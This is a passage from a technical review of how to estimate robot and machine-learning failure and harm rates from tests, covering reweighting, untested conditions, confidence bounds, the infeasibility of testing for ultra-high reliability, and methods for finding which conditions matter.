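Mistakes about combinations of conditions can be worse. In her thesis, O'Brien notes that an engineer may multiply the probabilities of independent conditions. If 10% of obstacles are slow and 20% of goals are distant, independence implies that 2% of runs have both. But if the slow obstacles are carts that only appear when the robot is loading a distant shelf, the true figure is 10%. Wiesbrock gives the example of lightning and storms, which can occur separately but often occur together and then do more damage. His method computes the joint probabilities from how often each condition occurs and how the conditions depend on each other, both of which the engineer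 supplies.

An engineer can also state a range for each probability and carry it through to the result. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) derives such a range from a log of past use. If m of M logged uses fall in a cell, the estimated probability of that cell lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the weight given to prior assumptions. With s = 2 and seven far goals in ten logged runs, the estimated probability of a far goal is 58% to 75%, and the predicted harmful rate in the two-cell example is 11.7% to 15%. With 70 far goals in 100 runs, the predicted harmful rate narrows to between 13.7% and 14.1%. These ranges cover only the choice of prior assumptions and leave out the ordinary sampling error of a short log.

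Tunctürk and colleagues applied the idea to a group of language models that read chemical hazard statements from web pages. The interval for the group's failure probability was 2.64 points wide when they fixed the share of simple cases at 20%, and 3.82 points wide when they let the share vary from 5% to 35%. In that case, uncertainty about the models' failure rates mattered more than uncertainty about use. Even a long usage log does not help if the use changes after the log ends.

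### Cells without tests

If a new kind of object appears at the workplace, such as a pallet truck that no test included, the measured failure rate for its cell is zero failures divided by zero runs, which is undefined. Chen and colleagues point out that importance weighting leaves such scenarios out of the estimate, however common they are in use.

Leaving the cell out of the sum lowers the predicted ML Dependability, as if every run in the cell had failed. It also dangerously lowers the predicted Harmful Undependability, as if none of those runs had done harm. The three predictions then add up to less than 1, which shows that a cell is missing. Rescaling them to add up to 1 removes that sign and assumes that the robot behaves around pallet trucks as it does on average elsewhere.

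O'Brien's thesis takes the cautious course and assumes the maximum loss in untested conditions. For harm, this gives a bound. If q is the total operating probability of the untested cells, then, leaving aside errors in the tested cells:

Σ p_O(cell) · H_test(cell) ≤ Harmful Undependability ≤ Σ p_O(cell) · H_test(cell) + q

with both sums over the tested cells only. Suppose pallet trucks appear in 5% of the factory's runs, and the other 95% keep the earlier mix of near and far goals. The tested cells contribute 0.95 × 14% = 13.3%, so the harmful rate lies between 13.3% and 18.3%. ML Dependability is at least 0.95 × 81.6% = 77.5%.

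The bound needs no assumption about how the robot reacts to pallet trucks, but it requires an estimate of how often they appear. It is also of little use when harm must be very rare. If harm is acceptable in at most one run in 1,000, the bound can show that a factory meets this limit only if the untested cells make up no more than a thousandth of its operation, even if the robot never does harm in the tested cells.

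A narrower bound requires an extra assumption. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, study the related problem of evaluating a new decision rule with data collected under an old one. For the part of the estimate that the data don't cover, they first derive worst-case bounds like the one above, which go back to the economist Charles Manski. They then narrow these bounds by assuming that the average outcome changes by no more than a fixed amount per unit of distance between two situations. For example, if the collision rate was 5% at the fastest tested speed and can change by at most 2 points for each additional inch per second, it must lie between 1% and 9% at a speed 2 inches per second higher.

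Khan and colleagues recommend varying the assumed limit to see how much the conclusion depends on it. Test results can suggest the wrong limit. Someone who had tested the simulated robot only with goals up to 38 inches away would have seen no collisions and might have assumed that the collision rate changes slowly, but nearly a quarter of the runs with farther goals ended in a collision.

### How cells multiply

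As the number of variables k grows, most cells soon go untested, because dividing each variable into ten parts makes 10^k cells. The last column of the table shows the expected share of cells that receive no run when 100,000 test runs are drawn uniformly.

| Variables | Cells | Runs per cell (average) | Cells without a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 100 | 0% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10 | Under 0.01% |
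| 5 | 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

If operating conditions are also uniformly distributed, the worst-case rule adds the value in the last column to the upper bound on harm. With six variables, the bound then allows for harm in at least 90% of the robot's runs.

The limit comes much sooner on real hardware. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested π0, a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. The tests varied an object's position on an 11 × 11 grid, the table's height (three values) and a camera's viewpoint (three values). Excluding positions that the arm couldn't reach left 804 combinations for picking up a block. Running each combination once, at about a minute per run, takes more than 13 hours. With a fourth variable of ten values, running each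 combination once would take 134 hours.

Operation is rarely spread evenly over the cells, so testing a few of them can cover most of it. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) suggests ranking the cells by their operating probability and testing only the most probable ones, until the tested cells account for more than a chosen share of operation. If 500 cells out of a million hold 99% of a factory's runs and those 500 are tested, the worst-case rule adds only one percentage point. However, rare situations stay untested, and they may be the dangerous ones.

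Liao and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model to the combinations already tested and used it to predict the score in the others. They also used the model to choose the next test, picking the combination whose result would be most informative. In replays of the full set of results, this method typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials out of 100 to match the best accuracy reached with randomly chosen tests. They also found that the loss from two changes together, such as a new camera viewpoint and a new table height, was about the sum of the losses from each change alone.

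If effects always added up, a tester could measure each variable separately, and six variables would take dozens of measurements instead of a million. But the simulated robot's failures don't add up this way. A slow obstacle makes the robot fail when the goal lies beyond the obstacle's path, and makes no difference when the robot can reach the goal without crossing that path. Liao and colleagues scored progress on the task, such as how close the gripper came to the block, and did not measure harm. Harm often depends on combinations of conditions, so a model that fits average progress well may miss it.

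### Variables missing from the description

Suppose a robot drops 1% of dry parts and 11% of oily ones. In the tests, 10% of the parts were oily, but nobody recorded which. The measured drop rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2% for every combination of lighting and position. In a factory where 60% of the parts are oily, the true rate is 7%. An engineer who reweights the tests by lighting and position will still predict 2%, because the cells don't separate oily parts from dry ones.

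The missing variable does not harm the prediction if it has the same distribution in both places, since the average within each cell already includes it. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) calls variables associated with a model's errors "prediction error modifiers". Test results give a biased estimate when these variables have a different distribution in the new population, and more data from the same tests will not remove the bias.

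Chen and colleagues measured how an incomplete description of the shift affects performance estimates. Their method, Mandoline, lets users write simple rules that group the data, such as whether a sentence contains the word "not", and reweights by these groups. On language and image tasks, its error was up to three times smaller than that of standard importance weighting when the groups captured the whole shift, and up to two times smaller when they were incomplete and imprecise. An imperfect list of variables can therefore still help, although these tasks involved no physical harm.

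Including every recordable variable can also cause problems. If all tests took place in the morning and the robot works in the afternoon, including the time of day leaves every operating cell untested, even if the hour has no effect on the robot. Chen and colleagues recommend leaving out variables that change between testing and operation but don't affect performance. Deciding which variables matter requires separate evidence, because a list drawn up by experts may omit an important one, such as the friction of the parts.

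### Behaviour that changes in use

Reweighting also requires that a scenario lead to the same outcomes in use as in testing. Updating the network immediately breaks this assumption, since the old averages describe the old policy. The assumption also breaks, less obviously, when people learn how the robot behaves.

In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) had people share a simulated road with an autonomous car programmed to make them slow down. Each person met the car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The 45 online participants chose whether to yield or pass, and they passed more often at the end than at the beginning. The change was clear on the highway and at the intersection but not at the roundabout, where people had rarely yielded even at the beginning. Ten others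 drove with a steering wheel and pedals, and the car also slowed them down less by their last encounter. They had practised without the car until they reached expert-level scores, so better driving skill is unlikely to explain the difference.

The study didn't measure collision rates, and a car built to obstruct other drivers may provoke more adaptation than a robot arm would. But people responded differently on the first and last encounters, even though the road layout and the car's method of choosing its actions stayed the same. Tests with volunteers who have never met a robot before therefore measure how the robot performs before people have adapted to it.

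They could add the number of earlier encounters as another variable and invite the same people back. But the operating probabilities would then depend on the robot's policy. Sagheb and colleagues expect that drivers may learn to be aggressive around a car that always yields. Making a robot more cautious may therefore change how often people step in front of it, and the engineer would need to estimate p_O again from people who have worked beside the new version.

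## How many tests it takes to bound rare harm

The predicted harmful rate of 14% in the two-cell example comes from a limited number of runs, and repeating the tests would give a slightly different figure. In 2019, O'Brien and colleagues left confidence intervals to future work and suggested basing them on the number of test runs in each cell. The calculation is short when failures are common, but it gets harder when no test ends in harm.

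### The margin of error of a prediction

If a cell has a harmful rate q and N independent test runs, the measured rate has a variance of q(1 − q)/N. Reweighting multiplies the rate by the cell's operating probability, and so multiplies the variance by the square of that probability. The variances of separate cells add up:

Variance = Σ p_O(cell)² · q(1 − q) / N

In practice, testers substitute the measured rate for q. The square root of the variance is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the prediction. Suppose a cell makes up 30% of operation, and 10 of its 100 test runs were harmful. It adds 0.3² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 100 = 0.000081 to the variance, which on its own would give a standard error of 0.9 percentage points.

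In the two-cell example, 40 of the 200 far-goal runs were harmful, and far goals made up 70% of operation. The predicted harm rate of 14% has a standard error of 2.0 points, so its 95% interval runs from about 10% to 18%. The unweighted test result of 4% had a standard error of only 0.6 points. Reweighting tripled the standard error because it put most of the weight on the cell with the fewest runs. If the tester had split the 1,000 runs in the factory's proportions, the standard error would have been 1.1 points.

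The formula treats the operating probabilities as exact. It also fails for the near goals, where none of the 800 runs was harmful. With q = 0, it gives a variance of zero, even though 800 harmless runs can't rule out harm.

### When no test ends in harm

If the true harmful rate is p, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. At a rate of 3%, the chance of 100 clean runs is 0.97^100, or 4.8%. Higher rates make 100 clean runs less likely, so 3% is a 95% upper bound. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for other values of n gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For the 800 near-goal runs, the bound is 0.375%. Near goals make up 30% of operation, so they could add as much as 0.11 percentage points to the predicted harm.

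The simulated robot caused no harm in roughly 60,000 test runs with goals under 30 inches. These runs fill 600 cells with about 100 runs each, so any one cell could still have a harm rate as high as 3%. If a workplace produces these scenarios in the same proportions as the tests, all 60,000 runs count together, and the bound on the overall harm rate is 3/60,000, or 0.005%. If the robot instead repeats scenarios from a single cell, only that cell's 100 runs count directly, and the bound is 3%, which is 600 times higher.

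### Trial counts on real robots

Tests on real robots are much smaller. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, surveyed 13 papers on vision-language-action (VLA) models, such as π0, which control robots using camera images and written instructions. The papers usually used 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none reported confidence intervals. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, reviewed 113 papers on robot hands, 89 of which included real-robot experiments. Nineteen of those 89 didn't state the number of trials. Among papers that gave a count per condition, the most common count was 10 and the median was 15.

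If a policy succeeds in 10 of 20 trials, the exact 95% interval for its success rate is 27% to 73%. Many papers that report intervals use Wilson's approximation, which gives 30% to 70% here. For a measured rate r in n trials, with z = 1.96, its limits are:

[r + z²/2n ± z·√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Unlike the simple standard error, this interval does not shrink to zero when every trial succeeds. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), for example, reports an interval of 72% to 100% for ten successes in ten trials. The table below gives Wilson intervals for a policy that succeeds half the time, and the exact one-sided bound for a policy that never fails.

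| Trials | 95% interval if half succeed | 95% upper bound on failures if all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% to 76% | 26% |
| 20 | 30% to 70% | 14% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 3% |
| 380 | 45% to 55% | 0.8% |

In *CLIFT*, Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tested a humanoid robot 100 times on each of three tasks, such as inserting a bottle into a carrier, and reached success rates close to 100%. Even 100 successes in 100 trials would be consistent with a true failure rate of 3%. They also used each round of trials to train the next version of the policy, which then needs its own trials.

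Arkhangelskiy's own tests include a measurement closer to harm, the share of runs in which an operator stopped a robot arm for safety as it moved objects between bins. This happened in 4.2% of 165 runs with π0.5, a VLA model, and 2.0% of 151 runs with ACT, a smaller policy. The Wilson intervals are about 2% to 8% and 1% to 6%, so even these comparatively large tests cannot show which policy is safer.

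All these intervals assume independent trials. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. The setup can affect results more than chance does. In Arkhangelskiy's tests, one policy's completion rate changed by 22 percentage points depending on whether the camera and a bin were on the same side or opposite sides. More trials in one arrangement would narrow the interval without revealing this difference.

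### Comparing policies and stopping early

Comparing two policies takes more trials than many papers report for one. According to *Physical AI*, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% and a 70% success rate requires about 356 trials per policy. Matching the trials, so that both policies start from the same arrangement, reduces the number needed. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points, assuming that the two policies' outcomes differ in 30% of the pairs. According to Arkhangelskiy, detecting a difference of 5 points requires 600 to 1,500 pairs.

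A tester can save trials by stopping as soon as the result is clear. With an ordinary significance test, however, checking after every trial makes it more likely that the tester will mistake a lucky streak for an improvement. Sequential tests account for the repeated checks. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduced one for results scored as success or failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to partial credit, so that a policy that completes 90% of a task scores higher than one that never moves.

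The method keeps a score that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, it multiplies the score by 1 + ξ(r_new − r_old), where r_new and r_old are the two policies' results on a scale from 0 to 1. The factor ξ, also between 0 and 1, depends only on earlier trials. The tester declares the new policy better if the score reaches 20. If the new policy is no better, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. With ξ fixed at 0.5, eight pairs in which only the new policy succeeds are enough, since 1.5^8 is 25.6. On data from more than 4,500 hardware trials and 2,000 simulated ones, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests.

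Early stopping can quickly expose a robot that causes harm often, but it cannot reduce the number of runs needed to show that harm is rare. If a rule approves any robot that completes n runs without harm, a robot that causes harm at rate p per run has at least a (1 − p)^n chance of approval. Keeping that chance below 5% requires about 3/p harmless runs when p is small, which is the rule of three.

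### From runs to three million hours

Safety requirements for continuously operating machines usually limit failures per hour. The simulated robot completes 36 runs of 100 seconds in an hour, so a bound of 0.005% per run allows 0.0018 collisions per hour, or one every 556 hours. The rule of three also works in hours, so after T hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound is about 3/T failures per hour. The 60,000 collision-free runs total 1,667 hours, which gives the same bound of 0.0018 per hour.

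Suppose a factory requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, which is within the range that machinery standards use. Showing this by testing alone takes about 3 million failure-free hours, or 342 years for one robot running day and night. For the simulated robot, that is 108 million runs without a failure. If one failure occurs during testing, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million hours. If engineers retrain the policy to remove the cause, they have to start the test again.

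A thousand robots could accumulate 3 million hours in about four months. But they would all have to run the same policy under the operating conditions in question, and people near them would be exposed to the risk before anyone had measured it.

### The argument that testing cannot be enough

Two NASA engineers made the general case for critical software, with much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies on test at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Distinguishing this system from one ten times worse, with small chances of error in either direction, would require three failures and 342 years. (The figure matches the one for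 the single robot because both the target and the number of copies are 10,000 times larger.)

They also examined ways around the problem. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six recorded stages of debugging. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years at ten tests a second. Another is to run several separately written programs and combine their outputs by voting. If the programs fail independently, the calculated failure rate is tiny. But in an experiment with 27 versions of a program, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

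Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can process test inputs quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target falls from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years. Fast simulation works on the same principle. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University London agreed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test software is correct, including the part that checks whether each run succeeded.

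Littlewood and Strigini's original paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), had reached a similar conclusion through Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with an initial belief about the failure rate. They calculated that an observer who starts with no opinion and sees t₀ hours without a failure should give the system a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only a 0.1% chance of another million. An observer who expects a million failure-free hours after testing for a thousand must essentially have expected them before testing began.

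A good record with earlier products doesn't justify such a belief. If a development method has met its target in all n projects so far, an observer with no other information should put the probability that it will do so in the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten projects. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining such a record with clean tests gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. In 2011 they pointed out that they had not set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate, and said that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

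A target of one failure per million hours is also less strict than the targets Butler and Finelli ruled out, which started at one per 10 million hours. A large fleet of robots may therefore be able to run for enough hours to test it, but a laboratory is unlikely to.

### Using evidence from before the tests

Later Bayesian work tries to use prior evidence without overstating it. An engineer can rarely justify a complete probability distribution for an unknown failure rate, and the choice of distribution strongly affects the answer when tests produce few or no failures. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) instead ask the engineer for one limited statement, such as 90% confidence that the rate is no higher than a design goal. They consider every distribution consistent with that statement and report the least favourable result.

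Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate per hour is at or below the goal ε, and let p be the higher rate that the factory can accept. After n hours without a failure, the confidence that the true rate is at or below p is at least:

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Suppose the requirement p is one failure per million hours and the design goal ε is one per 10 million. Someone who starts with 90% confidence in the design goal reaches 95% confidence in the requirement after about 830,000 failure-free hours, instead of 3 million. Starting from 80% takes 1.7 million hours, and starting from 50% takes 3.3 million, which saves nothing. The method can therefore cut testing substantially, but only for someone who already had good reasons to trust the robot.

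For autonomous vehicles, Zhao and colleagues suggest that such reasons can come from a simple safety subsystem with no learned component, because engineers can verify it by conventional means. They accept that some targets will remain too strict to verify in practice.

The records must also distinguish between kinds of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. It finds that records with only the total number of failures can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. This is another reason to log task failures and harmful failures separately.

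### Searching for failures

In random testing, most runs produce no failures. O'Brien and colleagues mention two alternatives from 2018. Mullins and colleagues tested autonomous vehicles in scenarios along the boundaries where performance changed quickly. Uesato and colleagues used an adversarial search for scenarios that cause catastrophic failures.

Such targeting would reduce the number of runs needed to test the simulated robot, because all its collisions fell within the 23% of test scenarios with the farthest goals. If a tester does 1,000 runs in only these scenarios, about 24% will end in a collision. Multiplying that rate by 23% gives an estimate of the collision rate over all scenarios, which was 5.47% under the testing conditions. The standard error of this estimate is 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for 1,000 runs spread over all scenarios, so random testing would need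 more than five times as many runs for the same precision. But the tester has to know that nearer goals are safe, and in this case that was learned from about 77,000 runs without a collision.

The general method is importance sampling, which applies the previous section's weights to tests deliberately concentrated on dangerous scenarios. It saves more tests as harm gets rarer. Suppose a robot causes harm in 20% of the scenarios where a child reaches across its table, and such scenarios make up one in 10,000 of its runs, so that one run in 50,000 causes harm this way. A thousand simulated runs of this situation would measure that rate to within about 6% (one standard error), whereas random testing would need 12.5 million runs. But if the situation actually occurs once in 1,000 runs, the estimate will be ten times too low no matter how many tests the engineer runs. Salako and Muhammad note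 that researchers have applied importance sampling to complete autonomous-driving systems, and that such accelerated methods typically need detailed data or validated models.

An adversarial search usually provides no such weights. It picks each scenario because earlier results suggested that a failure was close, so the probability of picking that scenario is unknown. If 50 of its 60 scenarios end in harm, the engineer learns that harm is possible and where to look for it, but the rate of harm in use could be 1% or one in a billion. A search that finds no harm gives no upper bound on that rate either, because the rule of three requires runs drawn at random from the operating conditions.

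The engineer can still use a failure found this way as a starting point. If a search shows that a robot drops parts when sunlight hits its camera from a low angle, the engineer can define a cell for low-angle sunlight, draw random scenarios within it and measure the failure rate. To predict how often these failures will happen in a particular factory, the engineer also has to know how often low-angle sunlight hits the camera there.

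## Finding out which conditions matter

An engineer can define a cell for low-angle sunlight only after learning that sunlight affects the robot. This was not a problem with the simulated arm, because three numbers determined almost every outcome. Far more can affect a camera-driven robot. Its input is an image of many thousands of pixels, and a shadow, a reflection or a slightly turned camera can change what the policy does.

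### One description, several outcomes

In 2019, O'Brien and her co-authors called conditions fully observed if the description of a scenario includes everything that affects the outcome, and partly observed if it leaves something out. They thought a constrained industrial setting might be fully observed. Images are always partly observed, because many different pictures fit a description such as "a tree in the rain".

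Suppose the description is "a pedestrian on a city street at night". A detector may find the person in one such image and miss the person in the next, who is wearing a dark coat, so the engineer records a rate, such as 30 misses among 100 such pedestrians. As with the oily parts that nobody recorded, this rate will be misleading if dark coats are more common in the new city, so the accuracy of a prediction depends on which features the engineer chooses to describe.

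### Choosing features by the information they carry

In the 2019 paper, experts chose which conditions mattered. O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues (2021) automated this choice in *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains*. Their method needs a labelled test set with context features, such as brightness or weather, listed for every example. It ranks the features, determines how many to keep, and divides the tests into cells using only those features, which form what they call the context subspace.

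The ranking uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. For the loss L (here 0 for a success and 1 for a failure) and a feature C, it is

I(L, C) = Σ p(ℓ, c) · log [ p(ℓ, c) / (p(ℓ) · p(c)) ]

where the sum runs over all combinations of a loss ℓ and a feature value c. It is zero if failures are equally common at every value of the feature. Suppose half the images are dark, and the detector misses 40% of pedestrians in dark images and 10% in bright ones. With logarithms to base 2, the uncertainty about whether it will miss a pedestrian is 0.81 bits, and brightness removes 0.09 of them.

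Time of day would also help to predict misses, but it mostly repeats what brightness already shows. The method therefore subtracts the overlap with the features it has already chosen:

Score(C) = I(L, C) − Σ I(C_chosen, C)

The method adds the highest-scoring feature to the list and repeats the calculation for the rest. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of chosen features, whereas calculating their joint information exactly soon becomes intractable.

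This shortcut can rank features badly. If time of day agrees with brightness in 90% of the images above, it carries 0.06 bits about misses but shares 0.53 bits with brightness, so its score is −0.47. A feature set by coin flip would score 0 and rank higher. The score also measures each feature's link to failures separately. If a robot fails only when exactly one of two lamps is on, and each lamp is on half the time, neither lamp alone carries any information about failures, so the method could discard both.

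More features describe the conditions better but leave more cells without tests. To choose how many to keep, O'Brien and colleagues randomly split the test set in half. They measure the failure rates in one half, use them to predict the average loss in the other, and repeat this 50 times for each number of features. They choose the number with the smallest average error. If the error doesn't fall as they add features, the available features are of little use for predicting failures.

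### The pedestrian test

O'Brien and colleagues tried the method on Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, with street images from across the United States in the Berkeley Deep Drive collection. They used 10,000 images for testing and described each pedestrian by nine features. The method kept three: image brightness, whether the pedestrian was on the road, and the type of scene (highway, residential or city street). With brightness divided into ten levels, these features made 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 cells. The researchers counted every pedestrian in an untested cell as a miss.

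With three features, the average prediction error between the random halves was 0.63 percentage points. This is little evidence of how well the method would handle a change of conditions, because both halves came from the same images. Each half held about 5,800 pedestrians, so chance alone would make their miss rates differ by roughly 0.5 to 0.7 points, and a prediction without any features would have done about as well.

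The harder test used the collection's other 70,000 images. The researchers sorted the pedestrians by day or night and by small or large group, then predicted the recall (the share of pedestrians detected) for each combination. The errors were about 0.5 to 2 percentage points for pedestrians off the road and 2 to 5 points for those on it. The actual recall ranged from 47% to 87%, so any single average would have been wrong by at least 20 points in at least one case.

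All the on-road predictions were too low, which errs toward caution. The test set contained 11,169 pedestrians off the road but only 484 on it, about 16 for each of the 30 on-road cells, and empty cells counted as misses. One on-road prediction, for large groups at night, had a significant error, but only one of the 70,000 images was in that category. The researchers also took the operating probabilities from the annotations of the new images, so the test assumed that the conditions of use were known exactly in advance.

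The predictions were worse for images from other collections, which were taken with different cameras. JAAD contains mostly daytime scenes from North America and Europe, and Cityscapes contains German cities by day in fair weather. The errors were around 10 points, and the smallest was 5, for pedestrians on the road in JAAD. The method underestimated recall for JAAD and overestimated it for Cityscapes. An engineer therefore can't correct for a new camera by subtracting a fixed margin learned from another one, and overestimating recall could lead them to deploy a dangerous detector.

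### A map of the network's internal representation

A camera's lens or the layout of German pavements may affect the numbers that the network computes from an image, even though brightness and scene type don't describe them. The second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers called the embedding, which the last layer turns into an answer. O'Brien, Bukowski and colleagues (2022) used the embedding instead of named features in *Mapping DNN Embedding Manifolds for Network Generalization Prediction*.

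The researchers fit a decision tree to the embeddings of labelled test images. Each branch compares one number in the embedding with a threshold, and training picks the numbers and thresholds that best separate correct answers from errors. An image reaches a leaf after at most ten branches, and each leaf serves as a cell with its own measured failure rate. For each leaf, they also record the lowest and highest test values of every number used on the path to it. These ranges define a box, though the researchers call it a convex hull.

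To predict performance at a new site, the engineer collects unlabeled images there and runs them through the network and the tree. An image outside its leaf's box counts as "unknown". Suppose that 700 of 1,000 new images reach a leaf with a 5% failure rate, 200 reach one with a 40% rate and 100 fall outside the boxes. The predicted failure rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 11.5%, and another 10% of the images are unknown. The engineer doesn't need to forecast weather or lighting, because the weights 0.7 and 0.2 come from the new images.

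The tree also predicts the rate of missed melanomas separately from the rate of false alarms, which are far less dangerous. This is close to the distinction between harmful failures and task failures, but the published scores combine both errors into one failure rate.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the map on recognising pedestrians, melanomas and animals, using three network designs and five new image collections, which made 15 cases. They compared it with the feature method in nine of them, since the animal images had no suitable feature labels. The map was more accurate in seven of the nine if they counted unknown images as successes, but in only three, with one tie, if they counted them as failures. Counting unknown images as successes usually worked better for pedestrians, while counting them as failures worked better in all six animal cases, and an engineer would have to choose between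 the two before seeing any labels.

The animal images included two of the largest shifts. One collection added night scenes to a task the networks had learned from daytime images, and the other had a third of the original resolution. AlexNet misclassified 20% of the first collection and 15% of the second. The published scores imply that the tree predicted failure rates of about 2% in both cases, with another 15% and 13% of the images unknown. The same calculation gives a larger gap for one of the melanoma classifiers, which was wrong on 41% of the new images while the map predicted about 12%. In such cases, the unknown share is a more useful warning than the predicted failure rate.

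A small unknown share is weaker evidence of safety. In two of the network designs, the embedding has 4,096 numbers, and each leaf checks at most ten of them. An image could differ from every test image in all the unchecked numbers and still count as tested. The researchers warn that a deliberately manipulated image may stay inside the box.

O'Brien tested both methods only on image recognition. In robot control, failure is judged over a whole run rather than on a single image, and the robot's own movements determine what its camera sees next. The good results for pedestrians therefore don't show how well either method would predict a robot arm's failures, though other researchers have since used embeddings with robot policies.

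### What unlabelled images cannot reveal

A simpler way to use unlabelled images is to measure the network's confidence in its answers. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use labelled data to set a threshold on this confidence. If the network is right on 90% of the labelled images, they choose the threshold so that its confidence exceeds it on 90% of those images. If its confidence then exceeds the threshold on only 75% of the images from a new site, the predicted accuracy there is 75%. On several standard image collections, these predictions were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

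Garg and colleagues also proved that, without assumptions about the shift, finding a model's accuracy from unlabelled data is as hard as finding the best possible model for the new conditions. It is at least as hard because anyone who could work out every model's accuracy without labels could pick the most accurate one.

Suppose two factories give a robot identical sealed boxes, which are empty in one factory and full of steel bolts in the other. The pictures taken before each lift are the same, so any success rate predicted from them is the same for both factories, even if the robot drops every full box. The engineer therefore has to assume something that the pictures don't show. The feature method assumes that the failure rate in each context stays the same, and the embedding map assumes this for each leaf. The confidence threshold assumes that the link between confidence and correctness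 still holds.

A few labelled runs at the new site can expose a badly wrong assumption. If the true failure rate were 10%, six or more failures in 20 independent runs would occur only about 1% of the time, so seeing that many would be good reason to reject a prediction of 10%. But 20 runs are far too few to confirm a prediction that harm is rare.

### Which shifts hurt manipulation policies

For robot arms, researchers have mostly looked for important conditions by varying one condition at a time. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) does this on a large scale in simulation, extending LIBERO, a popular set of tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. It defines 22 static shifts, which are in place before a run starts, and 20 runtime shifts, which occur during the run. It tests 17 policies on eight tasks.

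Without shifts, the policies succeeded in 64% to 98.5% of runs. Under static shifts, their average success rates fell to between 34% and 71%. Runtime shifts reduced success by an average of 26.5 percentage points. Success rates differed greatly between conditions, as the table shows for the VLA model π0.5 and two world-action models, which use predictions of how a scene will develop. Each figure in the table is the average success rate over the benchmark's four groups of tasks.

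| Static shift | π0.5 | Cosmos Policy | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| Reworded instruction | 93.3% | 93.3% | 97.1% |
| Different table texture | 94.2% | 96.7% | 95.8% |
| Different object colour or surface | 92.5% | 99.2% | 94.2% |
| Added clutter | 92.5% | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| Obstacle restricting the path | 17.5% | 14.2% | 88.7% |
| Camera moved or turned | 0.0% | 38.3% | 6.3% |
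| Delayed or altered control timing | 0.8% | 4.2% | 86.7% |

Changes in colour and texture hardly mattered, though a person would notice them at once. Moving the camera drastically reduced π0.5's success rate. Altered control timing left 15 of the 17 policies with a success rate of 5% or less, but LingBot-VA still succeeded in 87% of runs. Which conditions matter therefore depends on the policy, so an engineer can't copy the list from another robot. Timing also doesn't show in a single image, so a map of image embeddings could classify a scene as well-tested even though nearly every run would fail.

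The good results for reworded instructions need some caution, because rewording has no effect on a policy that doesn't use its instructions. When the researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless text, high-scoring policies still made nearly the same movements.

Performance also depends on when the change happens. LingBot-VA succeeded in 57% of runs when the target container was in a new place from the start, but in only 29% when the container moved during the run. The pattern was reversed for the camera. LingBot-VA succeeded in 6% of runs when the camera was displaced for the whole run and in 61% when it moved during the run, though in some cases that movement was only temporary.

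*LIBERO-Pro2.0* can help an engineer choose which features to record, but its averages don't predict performance in a factory. Every kind of shift counts toward the averages, however rare it is in practice, and the results depend on how far the designers chose to move each camera or object. The benchmark leaves out changes in mass and friction, and it scores only success, without counting harmful failures separately.

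### When shifts occur together

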